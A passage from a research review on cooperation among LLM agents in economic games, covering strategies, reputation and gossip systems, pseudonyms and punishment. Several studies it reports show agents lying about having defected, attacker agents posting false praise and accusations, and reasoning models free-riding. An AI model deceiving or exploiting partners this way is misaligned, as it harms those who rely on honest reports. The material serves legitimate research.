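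The improvement was largest in the repeated public goods game, where the score rose from 0.33 to 0.99. This suggests that the low starting score came from mixing good cooperators with poor ones. Against the final population, both versions of Gemini and Claude earned at least 1.49 of the 1.5 points that full contribution yields, while the other three models earned between 1.24 and 1.31. Free riding was no longer an advantage once most of the population cooperated.

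A model's early success can also depend on partners that later disappear. In one simulation of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen fell from second-best earner at the start to second-worst at the end.

The simulation selects only among the six models it started with, and their developers didn't build any of them to exploit contracts or to wait for a safe moment to defect. The high final scores therefore show only that cooperation can win against these six models, all of which date from 2025 or earlier.

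### What strategies do the models follow?

Average scores do not reveal how a model would respond to a given partner. Pal and colleagues measured this directly in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They described the previous round to a model, asked for its next move, and repeated each question 50 times. The prompt used neutral labels and said only that the game had several rounds. Four of the five models cooperated at these rates (in percent):

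| | First round | After both cooperated | After only the partner defected | After only the model defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 82 | 100 | 0 | 2 | 42 |
| **GPT-4o** | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 100 | 100 | 26 | 98 | 56 |

GPT-4o's answers matched grim trigger, as GPT-4's had. This strategy cooperates until the partner defects, then never cooperates again. Claude's answers matched Forgiver, which retaliates once and then offers to cooperate again. Gemini played something closer to "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats a move that scored well and otherwise changes it, so it keeps exploiting a partner that doesn't retaliate. GPT-5 was in between, going back to cooperating about half the time after exploiting a partner.

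All five were therefore fairly friendly to a partner they had just met, but not all were safe from exploitation. A partner that always defects against Forgiver alternates between 5 points and 1, which averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation. If the game might end, the defector comes out slightly ahead because the 5 comes first. Accordingly, Pal and colleagues find that Claude's strategy is an equilibrium only if the game never ends. It still won 12 of the 15 tournaments they held between the models' strategies, but most of its opponents were also willing to cooperate.

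The expected length of the game had surprisingly little effect on how the models played. With these payoffs, grim trigger is an equilibrium only if the probability of another round is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. Pal and colleagues tested probabilities of 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Claude played Forgiver at all four values, and Llama played grim trigger, which is an equilibrium at each of them. Gemini and GPT-5 cooperated less as the expected game got shorter, as they should in theory, but neither played an equilibrium strategy at any of the four values.

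In a separate test, every pair of models played a ten-round game. When the researchers said that it would last at least ten rounds, all the models cooperated throughout. When they said that it would last exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round and the other four models still cooperated to the end. Those four passed up a gain for which their partner could not have retaliated. No model defected earlier, although a player who expects both sides to defect in the last round has no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

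The models responded more to how much the giver lost by cooperating. Pal and colleagues kept the recipient's gain from a gift at 10 points and raised the giver's loss from 0 to 10. As the loss rose, GPT-5 moved from the Forgiver strategy towards constant defection, while Gemini and GPT-4o switched to harsher strategies. Claude again played Forgiver at every loss below 10 points.

### The same model under different instructions

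Adding one sentence to the prompt could change a model's behaviour more than any of these variations in the game. "Think about winning" had nearly the same effect on Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o as the instruction to exploit the other agent, but Llama continued to cooperate with partners that cooperated. With "Be a saint", four of the five models cooperated unconditionally, which would leave them defenceless against a partner with competitive instructions. "Think about fair outcomes" brought the behaviour of all five closer to Forgiver.

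The instruction "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defect almost always in Pal and colleagues' experiment, even though the game was repeated. CoopEval gave all its models much the same goal, but they cooperated 77% of the time in its repeated dataset swap. Its models were mostly newer, and all but one could reason before answering, whereas Pal and colleagues asked for a single letter. Reasoning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because Gemini scored the same in CoopEval with and without it. CoopEval also told its models that the partner would see each move and might respond to it later. Such a reminder may be enough to make a selfish model take the future into account.

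Knowing which model a stranger runs on is therefore of limited use. A buyer's agent may correctly identify the seller's agent as a copy of Claude, which cooperates readily under a neutral prompt, but it cannot see whether the seller told that copy to be fair or to win.

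## Does a record of past conduct make agents cooperate?

A buyer's agent cannot read the seller's prompt, but it may be able to find out how the seller treated earlier buyers. To supply this information, a reputation system must record what an agent did, judge the act by a rule that other agents share, deliver the judgement to the agent's next partner in time, and tie it to an identity that the agent cannot discard.

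Failure at any of these tasks can undo cooperation. If a buyer doesn't report being cheated, later buyers can't learn about it from the record. If agents disagree about whether a refusal was justified, others may refuse to deal with an agent that turned away a cheat. A warning doesn't protect the next buyer if it arrives after that buyer has paid, and a seller that can reopen under a new name has no reason to avoid a bad record.

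Failures at the four tasks also compound. In the dataset swap, agents must know more than half of their partners' records (q > c/b). If the failures are independent, agents must succeed at each task about 84% of the time, because 0.84 to the fourth power is about one half. With 80% success at each, they would recognise only 41% of defectors. When b is five times c, as in several of the experiments below, 67% success at each task is enough.

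### Learning what a label means

Even a system that completes all four tasks may not change how agents behave. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) randomly paired ten Q-learning agents to play a donation game in which both players could give. Each agent saw only its partner's label, 0 or 1. A central program assigned the labels using a norm called stern judging, which gives an agent a 1 for cooperating with a partner labelled 1 or defecting against a partner labelled 0, and a 0 otherwise. In theory, once all agents cooperate only with partners labelled 1, no other strategy can take over.

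The agents hardly ever learned that strategy. At b/c = 5, they cooperated about as little as they did under a useless norm that gave everyone a 0. At b/c = 10, cooperation reached about 40%. Evolutionary models, in which agents copy their more successful peers, predict at least 70% at b/c = 5. This happened because a good label helps an agent only if others reward it, and early in training agents act nearly at random. A bad label therefore doesn't lower an agent's payoff, while defecting saves c.

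Anastassacos and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to fix some agents permanently as reciprocators, which cooperate only with partners labelled 1. When these made up a fifth of the population, the remaining agents learned to do the same. The other remedy, "introspection", adds to an agent's reward what its policy would earn against a copy of itself. Suppose this part has weight w and the real payoff has weight 1 − w. If an agent meets a partner with the same label as its own, cooperating changes its reward by

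w(b − c) − (1 − w)c = wb − c,

which is positive if w > c/b. This is the same threshold as for assortment, because playing against oneself is a way of always meeting one's own type.

Introspection gave agents a reason to cooperate but did not determine which label they rewarded. Some learned to cooperate with partners labelled 1 and others with partners labelled 0, and cooperation rose no higher than about 75%. If all agents cooperate only with partners labelled 0, stern judging labels everyone 0 and everyone cooperates, so cooperation fell short only because the two groups coexisted. With a moderate amount of introspection, reciprocators making up 5% of the population were enough to get agents to reward the same label, and cooperation reached at least 90%.

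The task becomes harder without a central judge. In a further experiment, a randomly chosen agent labelled both players after each encounter, for no reward. With half the population fixed as reciprocators, the learners reached only 30% cooperation, but adding introspection raised this to 80%. In about three quarters of these cases, the agents settled on image scoring, which judges an agent by its last move alone. Anastassacos and colleagues call the result stable, but that stability may depend on the fixed agents, which kept refusing to cooperate with defectors even though image scoring penalises them for it.

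McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, built the concern for reputation into the reward. They trained 120 agents and recruited 120 people to play Clean Up, the river-cleaning game, in groups of five. Players could tell one another apart and see who had cleaned in some rounds, but looked largely alike in others. Each agent lost reward for cleaning less than the group's average, and about a fifteenth as much for cleaning more. The formula resembles the guilt and envy penalties that Hughes and colleagues used earlier, but it compares contributions instead of earnings, which partners usually cannot observe.

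When players were identifiable, both agents and people cleaned more, earned more, and took turns at the river instead of dividing it into territories. The turn-taking is better evidence for the model than the extra cleaning, because the model's penalty directly encourages cleaning but does not involve turns. However, the agents did not learn for themselves that a good reputation is beneficial. Groups also stayed together for a whole round, so people may have cleaned to avoid retaliation or fines from the same four partners, and no record followed them to a new group.

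### Gossip between language models

A language model does not have to learn the meaning of praise and blame by trial and error, because its training text is full of both. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, whose theoretical results came up earlier, tests whether self-interested models can use this knowledge to build reputations without a central authority. Zhu and colleagues had nine agents, all running on the same model, play a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1. Every pair met once, so each agent had four chances to give and received a decision from four others. The prompt told each agent to maximise its own long-term reward. An encounter went as follows:

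1. The giver reads the public log and its own memories, writes a short reflection, and gives or refuses.
2. The recipient, which is the only witness, chooses one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a public message in that tone.
3. The message goes into a permanent log, which all agents can consult before they next act or write.

In one version, the prompt described the game as endless, with each round worth 1% less than the one before, but the researchers stopped it after 36 encounters. In another, the agents knew the game would end after 36 encounters. The table shows how often givers cooperated, in percent. Zhu and colleagues class the first four models as reasoning models.

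| | Endless, no gossip | Endless, gossip | Known end, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning** | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| **o4-mini** | 0 | 98 | 2 |
| **Kimi K2** | 0 | 73 | 0 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 0 | 69 | 0 |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 36 | 99 | 96 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning** | 0 | 94 | 0 |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 0 | 94 | 54 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 8 | 60 | 0 |

Gossip raised cooperation in all eight populations, but not always for the same reason. The four reasoning models cooperated when, according to the theory, it was in their interest, and almost never otherwise. But GPT-4o mini gave nearly every time when there was gossip, even if the game had a known end. It also gave every time when a point in the next round was worth only 0.1 points now, which is below the theory's threshold for cooperation, c/b = 1/5 (the cost of giving divided by its benefit to the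 recipient). DeepSeek with reasoning never gave at that value, gave 80% of the time when a future point was worth 0.5, and always gave when it was worth 0.99.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more sensitive to incentives, and not inherently less cooperative as the results of Li and Shirado might suggest. Kimi K2 fits this account poorly, since it gave about half the time even when future rewards counted for almost nothing. The averages come from only five runs per model, and Qwen's 69% has a standard error of 24 points, so its runs differed widely. In a second game, five agents met in changing pairs, and both partners chose at the same time whether to give. With gossip, Llama gave only 17% of the time, while DeepSeek with reasoning again reached 100%.

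The models mostly used the log to praise cooperation. When a giver refused, the reasoning models usually criticised it, while the other models tended to post neutral comments. The gap was small in the second game, where 43% of the reasoning models' responses to defection were negative in tone, compared with 38% of the other models' responses.

Zhu and colleagues also built a market with six sellers and six buyers, in which sellers could save money by supplying poor quality and buyers could post reviews. Buyers chose between a cheap standard product and an expensive customised one, which was worth its price only if the seller was likely to supply good quality. With reviews, sellers run by DeepSeek's reasoning model raised their share of high-quality goods from 11% to 99%, and the customised product's share of purchases rose from 8% to 95%. Kimi's sellers also reached 99% high-quality goods,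 but its buyers still chose the customised product only 38% of the time, so the sellers earned less than they had without reviews.

### How much has to be in the message?

Zhu and colleagues replaced the written messages with a single digit, 0 or 1, to find out what the messages contribute. One version of the prompt defined 1 as approval and 0 as a warning, and the other left the digits undefined. They also ran a version of the original system that let givers post their own account of what they had done. The table gives cooperation rates in the endless game, in percent.

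| | Written messages | Digit, meaning agreed | Digit, no agreed meaning | Messages, giver also reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning** | 100 | 100 | 82 | 100 |
| **o4-mini** | 98 | 99 | 20 | 94 |
| **Kimi K2** | 73 | 56 | 3 | 22 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 69 | 36 | 19 | 0 |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 99 | 100 | 99 | 92 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning** | 94 | 100 | 87 | 73 |
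| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 94 | 81 | 10 | 15 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 60 | 47 | 26 | 71 |

Most of the models cooperated much more when the prompt explained what the digits meant. Without that explanation, cooperation between o4-mini agents fell from 99% to 20%. In one of its reflections, o4-mini wrote that signals with no agreed meaning could not enforce reciprocity, so giving had no credible future benefit. The Q-learning agents failed because of the same problem, which a single sentence in the prompt largely solved for these models. Four of the models did better still when they could use full sentences, and the other four did just as well with a digit whose meaning was agreed.

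This may help explain why records produced so little cooperation in Tewolde and colleagues' CoopEval, where agents saw lists of past moves under neutral names, with no judgment of those moves. But CoopEval's dataset swap also differed in other ways. A gift gave the recipient twice what the giver lost instead of five times, play was expected to end much sooner, and agents saw three rounds of history instead of the full log. No experiment has yet varied these differences one at a time.

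### False reports

The log in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* contained false messages even when nobody had planned any. A Gemini agent that had just received nothing praised the giver for cooperating. A Qwen agent that had received a gift accused the giver of defecting and urged others to withhold help. Recipients had little to gain from such errors, and cooperation usually continued despite them.

Givers do have a reason to lie, and the last column of the table shows how often they told the truth when they could lie. Recipients also posted reports, so a giver who lied risked being contradicted immediately. DeepSeek with reasoning told the truth every time, and o4-mini did so 97% of the time. Qwen's agents never gave, and admitted it in only 36% of their reports. One of them reasoned that it had no track record in the first round and that later partners might not know which of two conflicting reports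 to believe. Llama's agents gave 15% of the time and told the truth 15% of the time, as one would expect if they nearly always claimed to have given.

Zhu and colleagues stress that most of the eight models continued to cooperate, but the cooperation rates of three fell by 51 to 79 percentage points. Agents that refused to cooperate and lied about it also harmed themselves, because a population in which every agent does this earns nothing.

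In a harsher test, two attackers always defected, praised each other and accused honest agents of misconduct. With most models, honest agents still earned more than the attackers on average, because they compared the log with their own experience and stopped giving to partners that had cheated them. The rules also limited the damage. No pair met twice, so an attacker could receive at most one favourable review from its accomplice, while every other recipient could criticise it. But an owner with fifty agents could post far more praise than its victims could post complaints. Security researchers call this use of many false identities a Sybil attack. An agent's own experience also protects it less in a large market, where most buyers have never dealt with the seller before.

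Reports can also mislead by omission. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested a system called RepuNet on 20 GPT-4o mini agents, some prompted to care about the group and others about themselves. After each encounter, an agent wrote an assessment of its partner, scored it from −1 to 1, and decided whether to gossip and whether to keep the partner as a contact. About 90% of the gossip in one scenario was positive. If agents rarely report bad conduct, later partners can't tell a defector from a newcomer, because neither has been praised. People can be reluctant to complain too. eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback when a trade deserved it.

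RepuNet nevertheless worked well. The table shows the cooperation rate in each of RepuNet's three scenarios, averaged over the last five rounds of five runs. In the energy scenario, agents chose whether to join a voluntary saving programme. In the investment scenario, a trustee could keep or break its promise to share the proceeds.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
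| **Full system** | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| **Without gossip** | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| **Without reputations** | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| **Without either** | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Removing gossip made almost no difference, so agents must have relied mainly on what their partners had done to them. RepuNet is therefore better evidence for direct reciprocity and selective contacts than for indirect reciprocity between strangers. Zhu and colleagues also object that RepuNet depends on agents instructed to be altruistic. Those instructions cannot explain the gap between the top and bottom rows, since Ren and colleagues varied initial preferences in every condition. But the full system might have done less well without them.

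Cooperation also depends on whether an agent's own choice will be public. In *SODE* (2026), models saw a partner's public score before choosing a move. Reasoning models distinguished more sharply between high and low scores than models trained only to follow instructions, and at most scores they cooperated more when their own choice would be public. In private, they sometimes defected more against partners with a score of +5 than against those with +4. The difference was small, but it points to a risk that a spotless record marks honest agents as easy to cheat in deals that leave no record.

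### The agent with no record

All of these systems need a policy for agents with no record. Treating newcomers as innocent seems fair and works if names are permanent. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked what happens if an agent can get a new name for free. Their game is the dataset swap with 1 point subtracted from every payoff. Players meet at random and can read the full history of every name. After each round, newcomers replace a fixed share of the players.

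With permanent names, everyone can cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rules in the previous round. In the dataset swap, an agent that cheats gets 3 points instead of 2. In the next round, it has to cooperate while its partner defects, so it gets 0 instead of 2. Cheating therefore brings no net gain as long as the chance of another round is at least one half. If agents can freely take new names, a cheater can avoid the punishment by returning as a newcomer each round and getting 3 points from another trusting partner.

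The remedy is to put newcomers at a disadvantage in their first round. An established agent defects against a newcomer, and the newcomer has to cooperate anyway. After that round, others treat the newcomer as established. An agent that cheats and then changes its name now gains 1 point from cheating but gives up 2 as a newcomer, so it does better to keep its name if it is likely enough to play again.

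Honest newcomers face the same penalty as returning cheats, because nobody can tell them apart. Each encounter between a newcomer and an established agent produces 3 points in total instead of 4. Suppose a tenth of the population is new in each round, and newcomers cooperate with each other. Then 18% of encounters pair a newcomer with an established agent, and the population loses 9% of the gain from full cooperation, even if nobody cheats.

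Other rules avoid this loss in theory. For example, all agents could trust newcomers until anyone defects and then defect forever, so that no one would gain by defecting first. But one malicious player or one mistake would end cooperation for good. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with a small chance of mistakes or malice, no equilibrium produces significantly more cooperation than paying dues does. Some distrust of newcomers is therefore unavoidable when new names are free.

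The language models in CoopEval cooperated more with partners that had no record than with partners that had just cooperated. Taken at face value, this means that an agent could cheat, change its name and then get better treatment than an honest agent with a good record. CoopEval did not allow agents to change names, so it could not measure how much damage this would do.

### Making identities harder to discard

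Friedman and Resnick consider two ways to trust newcomers safely. One is an entry fee for each name. In the dataset swap, the expected cost of a new name must be at least the 1 point gained by cheating. If the game continues with probability 0.9, this requires a fee of at least 1.11 points. An honest agent that needs only one swap would gain just 1 point from it, less than the fee, so the fee keeps out occasional users as well as cheats. A slow registration process has a similar effect, but it wastes users' time, whereas a fee goes to someone.

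The other is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. A certificate provider gives each person only one name for each market or forum, so they cannot start again under a new one. Encryption prevents anyone from linking that name to the person's real identity or to their names elsewhere. Friedman and Resnick argue that people would choose such identifiers because committing to a lasting record earns them trust from the first encounter. The identifiers would also stop one person from posting reviews under many names.

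For AI agents, the certificate would have to belong to the person or firm behind the program, because programs are so easy to copy that a limit of one name per program would restrict nobody. The buyer can use the identity check proposed in Binding Agent ID to verify which agent it is dealing with, but a seller's record restrains the seller only if its owner cannot register another agent. Escrow, as in TessPay, avoids the newcomer problem by making a record less necessary.

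An agent's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. If the owner replaces the model or changes one line of the prompt, the agent's good record describes a program that no longer exists. The record can still give the owner a reason to keep the agent cooperative, because the new version's conduct is recorded under the old name. That incentive weakens when the owner plans to leave the market and has no further use for the name. Friedman and Resnick mention a model by Tadelis in which owners can privately sell their names when they leave, which gives them a reason to keep the record clean until then.

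## Does punishing defectors help?

A bad record harms a seller only because later buyers refuse to deal with it or cheat it in return. Both responses withhold cooperation. In the dataset swap, an agent loses nothing by doing this, since sending a known defector a worthless file saves the agent 1 point and denies the defector 2. In costly punishment, by contrast, the punisher gives up part of its own payoff to reduce someone else's. A buyer does this when it spends time on a complaint that may get the seller fined but won't recover the buyer's money.

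Such fines are most useful in groups. In a pair, an agent can retaliate by defecting or, where the rules allow, leaving. In a public goods game, an agent that withholds its contribution to punish a defector also hurts the other contributors, whereas a fine affects only its target.

### When a fine makes contributing pay

Suppose four agents have 20 tokens each and can put any number of them in a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four agents, so the contributor loses 0.6 and the other three gain 1.2 between them. After seeing what everyone contributed, each agent can buy punishment points. Each point costs the buyer 1 token and takes 3 from the target. The table shows how a round ends if one agent keeps all its tokens and the other three contribute all of theirs.

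| Contributors' response | Free rider | Contributors |
|---|---|---|
| **No fines** | 44 | 24 each |
| **One buys five points** | 29 | 19 for the buyer, 24 for the others |
| **Two buy two points each** | 32 | 22 for the buyers, 24 for the other |
| **All three buy two points each** | 26 | 22 each |

If the fourth agent had contributed too, everyone would have ended with 32 tokens, so free riding gains it 12. Contributing becomes the better choice once an agent expects more than four punishment points for keeping everything, which is a fine of more than 0.6 tokens for every token withheld. If all four agents believe the threat, they all contribute and nobody has to pay to fine anyone.

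The threat of a fine is hard to make believable. The agents buy points after the contributions are in, so a fine can't change what anyone contributed in that round. A contributor that buys five points on its own ends with 19 tokens, less than the 20 it would have had if nobody had contributed. If the four never meet again, only the free rider's next partners benefit if it behaves better. In a lasting group, a reformed free rider would bring each of the others 8 more tokens a round, so buying the points can leave a contributor better off, though it does better still if another contributor buys them.

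Second-order free riders, which contribute but leave the punishing to others, therefore have an advantage. When two of the three contributors buy points, the third ends with 24 tokens and the punishers with 22 each. If agents copy whichever strategy earns most, punishers gradually disappear and withholding contributions becomes profitable again. The advantage is small while almost everyone contributes, because punishers rarely have to fine anyone. Agents could also fine those who fail to punish, but imposing those fines costs tokens too, and the threat of fines can enforce any rule, including a harmful one.

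Fines also cost the group 4 tokens per point, so if all three contributors buy two points each, the group loses 24 tokens. The free rider's refusal to contribute cost the group only 12. The group comes out ahead only if the fines keep the free rider contributing for more than two further rounds.

### People fine strangers, and sometimes contributors

Self-interested people who will not meet again should never pay to punish each other, because they gain nothing by it. Fehr and Gachter, in *Cooperation and Punishment*, studied both groups that stayed together and groups of strangers formed at random. In a 2002 follow-up, they found that participants spent money to punish free riders even though they gained nothing by it. Cooperation flourished when participants could punish and broke down when they could not. The motive seemed to be anger at free riders, which may be why the threat worked,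 since angry people don't need to gain anything by punishing.

In 2008, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter compared societies using groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds, with the payoffs from the example above. In some societies, participants also fined people who had contributed a lot. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) describes this as retaliation by free riders against the contributors who fined them. These fines cancel the deterrent, because an agent that expects to be fined five points whether it keeps its tokens or contributes them still gains 12 by keeping them.

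People may also need to know why they are being fined. *Punish and Voice* (2013) used fines and messages in a public goods game and reported that punishment increased cooperation when it came with a signal of the norm.

### Language models that fines did not deter

Teo ran the game with four copies of the same language model, using open Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt said the group would stay together, so this is an easier test than one with strangers. The table gives average contributions, in tokens, in the last of the ten rounds. A positive number in the right-hand column means that agents that contributed more received more punishment.

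| | Without fines | With fines | Change | Punishment of contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 3.0 | 15.2 | about +12 | varies by society |
| **0.5 billion** | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| **1.5 billion** | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| **3 billion** | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| **7 billion** | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| **14 billion** | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
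| **32 billion** | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

Punishment raised people's contributions by about 12 tokens and slightly lowered every model's. This is partly because, without fines, people's contributions collapsed and the models' did not, so punishment had less of a decline to prevent in the models. But the models could still have contributed more, especially the 32-billion-parameter model, which kept 12 of its 20 tokens.

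Misdirected fines do not explain the result. The 3-billion-parameter model's contributions fell the most, although it showed no tendency to fine contributors. The 32-billion-parameter model mostly fined low contributors, which is what deterrence requires, and its contributions did not rise either.

The agents barely retaliated. For every model, the correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it imposed in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12. Teo concludes that the models that fined contributors did so by reflex, since they were already doing it in the first round, before anyone had been fined. The 1.5-billion and 14-billion-parameter models did show this pattern in the first round, but the 7-billion-parameter model mostly fined low contributors in that round.

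Teo's broader explanation uses level-k reasoning. A level-0 player does not think about the others, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level-0 players, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level-1 players, and so on. Suppose everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players average 50, a level-1 player names 33 and a level-2 player names 22. Teo argues that a language model takes its level from the general type of game and keeps it whatever happens during play, which would mean that it does not learn from being fined.

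Some of Teo's other tests support this. When told what the others would contribute on average, the 32-billion model adjusted its contribution about as strongly as people do, by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each one-token change in that average. But in the full ten-round game without fines, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' mostly stayed flat or rose. Telling the 32-billion model it was the final round almost never made it contribute less. The flat contributions are weaker evidence than they seem, though, because an agent whose partners all keep contributing has little reason to cut back.

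### Agents that choose whether to live with sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let agents choose between a group with sanctions and one without. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined a group and decided how many of its 20 tokens to put in that group's pot, which grew by 60% and was shared equally among the members. In the group with sanctions, members could then spend up to 20 more tokens rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the target 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took away 3. Agents saw the last five rounds, but everyone's identifier changed each round, so they could punish a free rider in the same round but not recognise it later.

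Gürerk and colleagues had run the experiment with people in 2006. Participants increasingly moved to the group with sanctions, even if they had first preferred the group without them. In the table below, free riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer. The human figure for choosing sanctions comes from the final rounds.

| | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Free riding | Punishments per reward | Average payoff |
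|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 18.3 | 93% | near 0 by the end | 1.66 | not given |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| **o3-mini, high reasoning** | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| **o3-mini, medium** | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
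| **o3-mini, low** | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| **o1-preview** | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models become free riders. This conclusion fits the two o1 models best. At the low and medium settings, o3-mini mostly gave about half its tokens each round and rarely free-rode. At the high setting, it swung between cooperating and defecting, and its agents ended with less than the 40 tokens each would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. The figures for o3-mini at the high setting and for o1-preview each come from a single run, while the others are averages of five.

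The researchers also had GPT-4o classify agents' stated reasons for their choices. About 28% of o1-mini's explanations for its contributions openly described free riding, compared with 0.1% for the models that became more cooperative. When choosing a group, o1-mini cited simplicity in 27% of cases, while the cooperative models hardly ever did. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that the group it had chosen had no way to enforce cooperation, so contributing nothing would maximise its payoff.

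People in the original experiment punished more than they rewarded, and every model did the reverse. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, whereas a token spent on punishment destroys 4 in total. This helps explain why GPT-4o, which almost never punished, earned more than Llama despite contributing 5 fewer tokens a round. Rewards can also deter free riding. With all seven agents in one group, an agent gains about 15 tokens by keeping its 20 instead of contributing them, so it earns more by contributing if free riding would lose it more than 15 tokens in rewards.

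It is unclear whether sanctions caused the high contributions. Every condition in the experiment included a sanctioning group, and a model inclined to contribute may also be inclined to join one. In one further run, the researchers cut the effect of a punishment token from 3 tokens to 1. Llama contributed as much as before, which suggests it was not contributing to avoid fines.

### Fines combined with messages

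Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested whether a one-word message before each move would increase cooperation. Their groups mixed four models from different developers and played ten rounds of a public goods game with fines.

| | Contribution rate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Pot times 1.6, no messages** | 48% | 184.4 |
| **Pot times 1.6, messages** | 71% | 127.5 |
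| **Pot times 4, no messages** | 55% | 457.9 |
| **Pot times 4, messages** | 100% | 480.0 |

With the smaller multiplier, messages led agents to contribute more and earn 31% less. Madmoun and Lahlou attribute the loss to agents being exploited and punished after they announced that they would cooperate. But exploitation alone cannot lower average earnings, because it only transfers tokens between agents. The higher contributions should have raised earnings by about a tenth, so the loss must have come from extra fines. The size of the loss is uncertain because agents without messages averaged 211.7 tokens in another part of the study, which apparently used the same game.

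The perfect contribution rate with the larger multiplier is less impressive than it looks, because the game is no longer a social dilemma. When the pot is quadrupled and split among four players, each agent gets back one token for every token it contributes, so it loses nothing by contributing.

Punishment had a clearer benefit in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2026). The study used the Diner's Dilemma, a game where friends split a restaurant bill equally and each is tempted to order the expensive dish. The agents followed strategies from a mathematical model by Boyd and Richerson and could imitate one another. Explicit punishment reinforced cooperation across different starting mixes of strategies, as the model predicts. This is evidence that language models can carry out a punishing strategy, but it does not show whether they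 would adopt one unprompted.

### Models, prompts or size

The prompts are the most likely problem in Teo's experiment. The prompts for the contribution decision, which Teo reproduces, never mention fines. If the models in the punishment condition received the same text, nothing told them before their first contribution that they could be fined, and later fines would have appeared only as lower earnings. People in such experiments know the rules from the start, so the threat of a fine alone can change what they do.

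The name of the fine also had a large effect on contributions. Teo called the punishment points "punishment", "deduction", "fee" or just "points", keeping the costs the same. The 14-billion-parameter model's final contribution ranged from 5.92 to 10.70 tokens depending on the name, a wider gap than the 2.18 tokens between the conditions with and without fines. When the points were called "fees", the 7-billion-parameter model contributed 16.03 tokens, slightly more than it did without fines. Teo attributes the general fall in contributions to the economic cost of the fines, not the wording, but differences this large make the comparison between the conditions with and without fines unreliable. The software also counted answers it couldn't read as zero punishment, so agents may have tried to fine more often than was recorded.

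Madmoun and Lahlou found that text had an even stronger effect. Before the game with fines, some agents played short prisoner's dilemmas and similar games, and Claude Opus 4.1 summarised the lessons. Agents that read these summaries averaged 153.6 tokens, compared with 251.1 for agents that had played the same games but read only neutral advice. Many of the agents that read the summaries reasoned that betrayal was inevitable. In a separate group that had played only a short public goods game beforehand, one agent fined a player for contributing 10 tokens when others had given 12 to 15, because a lesson had stressed immediate punishment.

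Prompts don't fully explain the models' behavior, since the models in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment behaved very differently under much the same rules. When the researchers described the game as a community project, o1-mini free-rode in 46% of its decisions, down from 69%, while Llama still never did. This was again a single run, but the gap between the two models is large.

The effect of model size is harder to judge. Teo tested no models above 32 billion parameters, and fines did not work better at raising contributions in larger models. The largest model was better only at choosing whom to fine. Teo notes that frontier models in a benchmark by Affonso defect in the last round, so they seem to have foresight that these small models lack. Foresight should make an agent respond more to the threat of fines, but it could also make the agent less willing to pay to impose them.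 In Li and Shirado's experiment, o1 paid to punish a cheater less often than GPT-4o did, although DeepSeek's reasoning model was a slight exception. To separate these effects, researchers would need to run the same game on current models with and without fines, and announce the fines before anyone contributes.

### Learning what to punish

A reinforcement-learning agent starts out without any notion of what punishment is for, so it has to learn both when to punish and what others will punish. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, made every sanction public to help agents learn this. Agents could hit one another with a beam. Whenever one agent had another in range, a shared record stored what it saw and whether it fired. From this record, each agent trained a classifier, a network that estimated whether the group would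 punish the conduct in view. The agent then received an extra reward:

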